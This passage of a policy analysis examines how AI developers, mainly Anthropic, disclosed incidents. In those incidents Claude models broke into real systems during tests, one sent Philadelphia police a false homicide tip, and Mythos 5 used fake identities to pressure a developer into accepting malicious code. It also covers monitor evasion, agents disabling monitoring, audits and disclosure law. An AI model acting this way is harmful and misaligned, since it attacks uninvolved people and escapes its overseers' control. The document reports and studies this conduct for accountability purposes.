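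Anthropic did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is also why it gave less detail about each case. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, so officials could check its account even though the public could not.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune from the day after the report, identified one of the unnamed organisations as the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

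Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The tip was flagged as spam and the police did not investigate it, which supports Anthropic's claim that the practical effect was small. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

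Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it and 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The search may not have included this transcript, or Claude may have read it and judged it too minor to count. Either way, the finding of "no other cases of similar or worse severity" depended on Anthropic's threshold for severity, and the people affected might have set a different one.

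Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How Anthropic's view of the motives changed

In July, Anthropic called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, a conclusion based mainly on the models' written reasoning.

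By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thought the models showed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a narrow task.

The best evidence for this change comes from an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the session from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, and varied the evidence about whether the internet was real. Stronger signs that it was real raised the share of reruns in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the test in about 45% of reruns whether the evidence pointed to a real or a simulated internet. If a sincere belief that the internet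 was simulated had been the main cause, those actions should have become much rarer.

The model abandoned its original route only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct instruction from the operator stopped these actions completely.

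The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the events differently: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." This is close to Anthropic's July explanation, which Anthropic had largely abandoned in the September report. The description also doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which had identified the company it was attacking as real.

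Anthropic also became less optimistic about the research model. In July it had been cautiously optimistic because this model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In September it replayed the session from that point, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions carried another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic didn't know which was more likely, but the model had probably stopped by luck in the original session.

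The most damaging disclosure concerned Mythos 5's training. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on exercises that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, so the disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to publish findings that made it look bad.

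Anthropic corrected the September report too, a day after publishing it. The original version said that the malicious software had been online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had broken into several systems. Anthropic changed these to less than an hour and one system. The July report had been roughly right on both points.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Under the terms Anthropic announced in September, METR could read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the public account of what the models did and why still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

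### UK AISI's own incident

While Anthropic was preparing its July report, UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's own security tests. In this case, the internet connection was deliberate. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge to approve it. That person refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

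The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It published a report and a longer technical account a week later.

| Incident | When it happened | When and how it came to light | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
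| The early Opus 4.6 break-in | January 2026 | August, while staff gathered transcripts for METR | 9 September |
| UK AISI's tests | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July, through security monitoring | 4 August |
| The false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, in Anthropic's test logs | 9 October |

Once Anthropic had found its first three cases, it published them about as quickly as UK AISI published its own. But UK AISI took at most three days to notice what had happened, while Anthropic took about three months for its earliest July case and about seven for the one from January. UK AISI was also somewhat lucky. It was alerted because the model used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and it admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

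UK AISI also gave figures that are easier to interpret. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. These were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Anthropic's July figures show unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. But that total combines many different tests, so it is a poor measure of how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can reach the internet and can't complete its task.

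UK AISI was also more careful about motives. Five days after Anthropic had stated what its models believed, the institute wrote that it couldn't yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning from the technical account, including its remark that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

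Anthropic was more open in one respect, since it released a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in for other researchers to study. UK AISI also left out some details, and iTnews points out that the institute didn't name the other five models in the test.

UK AISI was also reporting on its own mistakes, so it had some of the same reasons as Anthropic to present them favourably. It admitted that it had set up some runs so badly that the model wrongly believed it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the task. It had also failed to reconsider open internet access soon enough as models improved. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, called the institute "a good group" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

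On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the figure of nine out of 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's September experiments don't settle the question. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models caused such harm only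 after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

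## How the cases compare and how outsiders can judge them

Outsiders could test some of Anthropic's claims in an afternoon and had no way of testing others.

| Case | Anthropic's main claim | Who could check it | Outside evidence | What changed, and what prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity fallback | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Users, for their own tasks; only Anthropic, for the overall rate | Complaints from professionals; UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | Fewer blocks in September and November, after user complaints |
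| Hidden limits, June 2026 | They affect about 0.03% of traffic | In practice, only Anthropic | None on the size of the effect | A visible fallback replaced them after two days of public criticism |
| Reduced skills and sabotage complaints | Anthropic doesn't degrade answers while serving the model, and did not train Claude to sabotage work | Users, for the reduced skills; only Anthropic, for the denials | Du's experiment on Opus 5.5; partial logs from users | No correction by early December |
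| Research sabotage tests | Mythos 5 shows very few signs of wanting to undermine its users or Anthropic | Evaluators with special access | UK AISI saw no unprompted sabotage, but Mythos 5 often continued sabotage already under way | No correction; UK AISI improved its own methods |
| Risk reports | The risk is "very low", later "low" | METR, using private material | METR agreed with the ratings but doubted much of the support | A revised account of training after METR's questions; a higher rating after the break-ins |
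| Unauthorised access | Three incidents, mainly due to faulty test arrangements | At first, only Anthropic | UK AISI's report on its own incident | A fourth incident, found while preparing for METR; a new account of motives from Anthropic's own experiments |

### What made some claims easier to check

Users noticed the cybersecurity fallback immediately because a message named the weaker model. Security professionals could then describe the work the fallback had interrupted. Critics of the hidden limits had no such examples and relied entirely on Anthropic's description of the policy. Even Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins until it searched its records.

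It also matters whether a claim concerns the company's choices or the model's conduct. Anthropic knows whether it alters answers while serving a model, so the main doubt about that denial is whether the company is honest. But Anthropic can be honest about why Claude attacked a real company and still be wrong, as it was in July. Most of the corrections in the table are to claims about the model's conduct.

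The two kinds of claim need different checks. Many employees would probably know about a secret policy, so whistleblower protections make one harder to conceal. When METR reviewed the pilot risk report, it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. That question can't reveal misbehaviour that nobody at the company has noticed. Finding such misbehaviour takes better searches and tests.

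A measured rate is usually more useful than a denial, because other people can repeat the measurement or find a fault in it. UK AISI found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, and readers can calculate which rates that result rules out. They can't do this with Arbus's statement that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work, but the statement is specific enough that a single training record could refute it.

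### Ways to judge a company's report on itself

People tend to believe a statement more when it harms the speaker, so Anthropic's admission that it had left useful exercises out of Mythos 5's training is credible. But a company can admit a smaller fault than the one it committed. In July, Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on how it had run the tests, which was embarrassing but easier to fix than a reckless model. "Overcaution" is likewise a milder fault than the sabotage that users alleged. Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one, so its July report is much better evidence that it publishes what it finds than that it looks without prompting.

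A company can also mislead people by choosing which true things to publish. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 left out the hidden limits, and its July report on the break-ins left out a deleted user account. In both cases, a reader would have needed another document to learn that something was missing.

The summaries on the Transparency Hub raise a similar but milder problem, because Anthropic highlights different tests for different models. For Sonnet 5.5 it chose political even-handedness and honesty, and for Haiku 5.5, elections and safety when the model acts as an agent. The full system cards contain more, but someone who reads only the summaries can't tell whether Anthropic left a subject out because the results were dull or because they were bad. Anthropic could remove this doubt by committing to a list of headline tests before it sees the results.

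The summaries include some bad news. In one test, a model had to carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5.

Stated methods and sample sizes let readers judge how far to trust a number. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate questions about elections, which is one question. In another test, which used 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. If each model's 610 attempts were independent, the margin of error for each figure would be about 3 percentage points. If a model always responded to the same request in the same way, the sample would effectively be 61 attempts, and the margin would be about 9 points. Either way, the gap between the two models is too small to rely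 on unless Anthropic compares them request by request.

Exact numbers can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's July count of 141,006 runs left out the set that contained the fourth incident. Readers should ask how a company chose which runs to count, as well as how many it counted.

Revision histories help readers see what a company has changed its mind about. But a log can be incomplete, as the one in the June system card was. Anthropic could keep every dated version online at almost no cost. Readers should be careful about counting corrections against a company, because one that doesn't look for its mistakes will publish fewer corrections.

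Repeat tests by other people are among the best checks when they are possible. Du's repeat with a longer time limit overturned a misleading first result, and UK AISI's second round of tests revealed a problem in Mythos 5. But testers can only repeat a test if they have the same system. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits in June, so nobody outside the company can now measure what those limits did.

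Reviewers with private access can check things that no customer can. For the pilot, METR graded Anthropic's reasoning, evidence and conclusions separately, so readers could see that METR agreed with a conclusion but found fault with the reasoning. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each deletion where it occurred. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of them.

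In one of its minor criticisms, METR wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the findings that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Doing this would improve almost any such report. If Anthropic had done it for the motives behind the break-ins, readers would have known in July how much the conclusion depended on Claude's written reasoning.

### How far a denial should change someone's mind

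An invented example shows why a denial is weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company secretly limits its model on some subject, and the company denies it. A company without a hidden limit would deny it 98% of the time. A company with one might admit it or decline to comment, but would still deny it 60% of the time. The chance of a hidden limit after the denial is:

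0.20 × 0.60 ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 13%

The denial lowers the chance only from 20% to 13%, because most companies would deny a limit whether or not they had one. An outsider then runs a test that a model passes 95% of the time if there is no limit and 30% of the time if there is. If the model passes, the chance becomes:

0.133 × 0.30 ÷ (0.133 × 0.30 + 0.867 × 0.95) ≈ 5%

If the model fails, the chance rises to about 68%. This test is slightly weaker than the one described for the June limits, which needed about 390 tasks on each side, so evidence of this quality takes a lot of testing.

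People who start with different opinions can use the same evidence. Someone who remembers June and starts at 40% would fall to 29% after the denial and about 11% after a passed test. The gap between the two readers would shrink from 20 points to about 7.

Outsiders would learn far more from a refusal to comment than from the denial. A refusal would raise the chance of a hidden limit from 20% to about 83%, since a company with no limit would almost always say so. A credible punishment for lying could make the denial more useful. If companies with a hidden limit denied it only 20% of the time, the denial alone would lower the chance to about 5%, the same level as the denial and the outside test together.

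### Reporting standards and transparency scores

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for describing safety tests in system cards and similar documents. Its first version, published in August 2025, covers only tests of chemical and biological danger. A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three frontier model reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate the standard, so the comparison can't show whether developers ignored it.

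In its present form, STREAM would not have changed any of the six cases, because none of them is mainly about chemistry or biology. A version for sabotage tests could have helped outsiders judge UK AISI's results in the June system card, if it required developers to publish the number of trials behind each percentage. But no reporting standard would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it wrote the report.

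The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a much wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 41. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that tied for last place.

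Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so Wan and colleagues prepared its initial report. They found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index.

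The index probably wouldn't have changed any of the six cases either. It comes out once a year and measures whether companies disclose certain kinds of information, while most of these disputes are about whether a particular statement was accurate or complete. It could still put pressure on Anthropic over a long-standing weakness in test reporting. The researchers found that companies often explained too little about their tests for outsiders to reproduce them.

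### Proposals for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more will not be enough, because some important details should stay confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. It calls for independent auditors to see the private evidence and report whether a company's safety claims are true. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. The last column below is a rough attempt to place METR's work on that scale.

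| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI | METR's review of the August risk report |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies | Possibly METR's staff inside Anthropic |
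| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Progressively more, until auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | None |

Audits of this kind would have made the most difference to the risk reports. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. METR's updated review of the February report appeared a month after Anthropic published a risk update on a stronger model. Under this rule, readers would have known how much of the review still applied. The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which METR's review of the pilot did not cover. In the November dispute, an AAL-2 auditor might have inspected the training records and the live service behind Arbus's denials.

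Auditors can be deceived even when they have good access. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. An AI company could likewise give auditors a model without the hidden limits in the version its customers use.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants outsiders to examine training as well as the finished model, because a model might behave badly halfway through training and learn to hide it by the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Apollo's proposal for three levels of access. Assessors would first test unfinished versions of the model, then examine the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs. This review would help most with Mythos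 5, because only Anthropic has described how the missing exercises affected it. It could also show how Anthropic held back Fable 5.2's research skills.

An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires independent audits of AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require such audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

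The law has two weaknesses. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors check whether a company complied with its own standards, so a company with low standards can pass easily. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports. An Illinois audit could have tested whether Anthropic followed its own rules in the August risk report, but it would have had little to do with the hidden limits unless Anthropic's safety framework had included a promise about them.

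### Disclosure law in California and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

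That definition excludes most of the disputed statements. Arbus's denials concerned the quality of Claude's research help, so a false denial probably wouldn't break this law. A false claim about how well Fable's safeguards resist attackers might break it, but one about how rarely they interrupt harmless work probably wouldn't. The risk reports are about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic could wrongly call that risk "low" without breaking the law, as long as its judgement was reasonable and sincere.

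SB 53 may have affected the hidden limits more than any other case. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model." A system card can serve as the report. It is debatable whether a hidden reduction in quality counts as a restriction on use, but Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have thought so. If they did, the company deserves a little less credit for disclosing the limits in section 1.5. The law doesn't require a developer to repeat the information in a launch post or tell individual users when a restriction affects them.

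Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Claude's break-ins affected outside organisations and apparently injured nobody, so they probably did not have to be reported.

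A broader definition would not have made Anthropic publish its first three cases sooner, because it disclosed them six days after finding them. The reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic's long delays came before discovery. Reports to the state are also exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

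Lawmakers had considered a tougher bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments that limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a version with annual outside audits, but the final law does not require them.

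In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to MINT Research, it requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This requirement is most relevant to Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by UK AISI. It might not have helped in that case, because the code doesn't entitle any particular institute to take part, and the European rules may not have applied to a model available only to selected US organisations. The requirement could also support deeper reviews of the risk reports,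 if "adequate" means more than the single document METR's reviewers had in October.

### How OpenAI and Google disclose similar conduct

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the closest comparison to Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret after that. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary because it found its cases in its own records.

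OpenAI did better on outside review. It agreed the scope of METR's investigation on 29 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August after six days on OpenAI's premises. No outside review of Anthropic's break-ins had been published by early December. However, the scope agreed for METR excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which was a serious gap. OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. As with Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, outsiders have only the company's description of what went wrong in training.

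In the transparency index's broader comparison, Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy some indicators that OpenAI did not, and all but two of those that OpenAI did. Only OpenAI disclosed enough about bug bounties for AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Neither OpenAI nor Google earned a point for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, but all three companies were in the middle group, which averaged 36 out of 100 and so disclosed rather little.

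Google took part in a promising experiment with outside testing in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. But AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially, and the public got a description of the method but no safety score. Flash-Lite was also the fastest and cheapest model in its family when Google released it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Google would handle bad news about its most capable model. The public learned more when Anthropic published UK AISI's unflattering results.

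### Objections to more disclosure

Some information would help attackers if published, which was part of Anthropic's case for hiding the limits in June. SB 53 offers a sensible compromise. Developers may remove information to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe the nature of the deletion and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI considers the requirement a forced disclosure of trade secrets and a violation of free speech, and that similar arguments could threaten other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries instead of suing, which suggests that they found this requirement tolerable.

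AVERI's test of Gemini shows how technology could reduce both problems. AVERI encrypted its questions and Google encrypted the model's weights. The questions and weights then went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The two sides approved the software in advance, the hardware confirmed that the approved software was running, and only AVERI could decrypt the results. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified the hardware's confirmation. A similar arrangement could let an evaluator run Fable 5.2's weights outside Anthropic's normal service.

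Such tests mostly take staff time. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, while the legal agreements and code review took much more effort. Anthropic can afford the staff time, but a small developer might not be able to. California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An auditor who depends on a company's money may go easy on it. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Anthropic's. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

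The risk of punishing candour is harder to deal with. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general used some of OpenAI's publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a less detailed report in September would have been safer.

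However, the suit is mainly about what OpenAI did. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection and missed signs that they had escaped. It also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would have created a different legal problem.

An invented example shows how penalties affect the decision to disclose. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in fines and lost business, while hiding it costs $50 million if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding it costs $5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. Reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. If regulators reduced the cost of reporting to $5 million, that threshold would fall to 10%.

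A reduced penalty would have mattered most in cases like Anthropic's break-ins, where the victims hadn't noticed and discovery was unlikely. Regulators wouldn't need to excuse the conduct. They could still make a company fix its testing, while treating an incident it reported promptly more leniently than one somebody else discovered.
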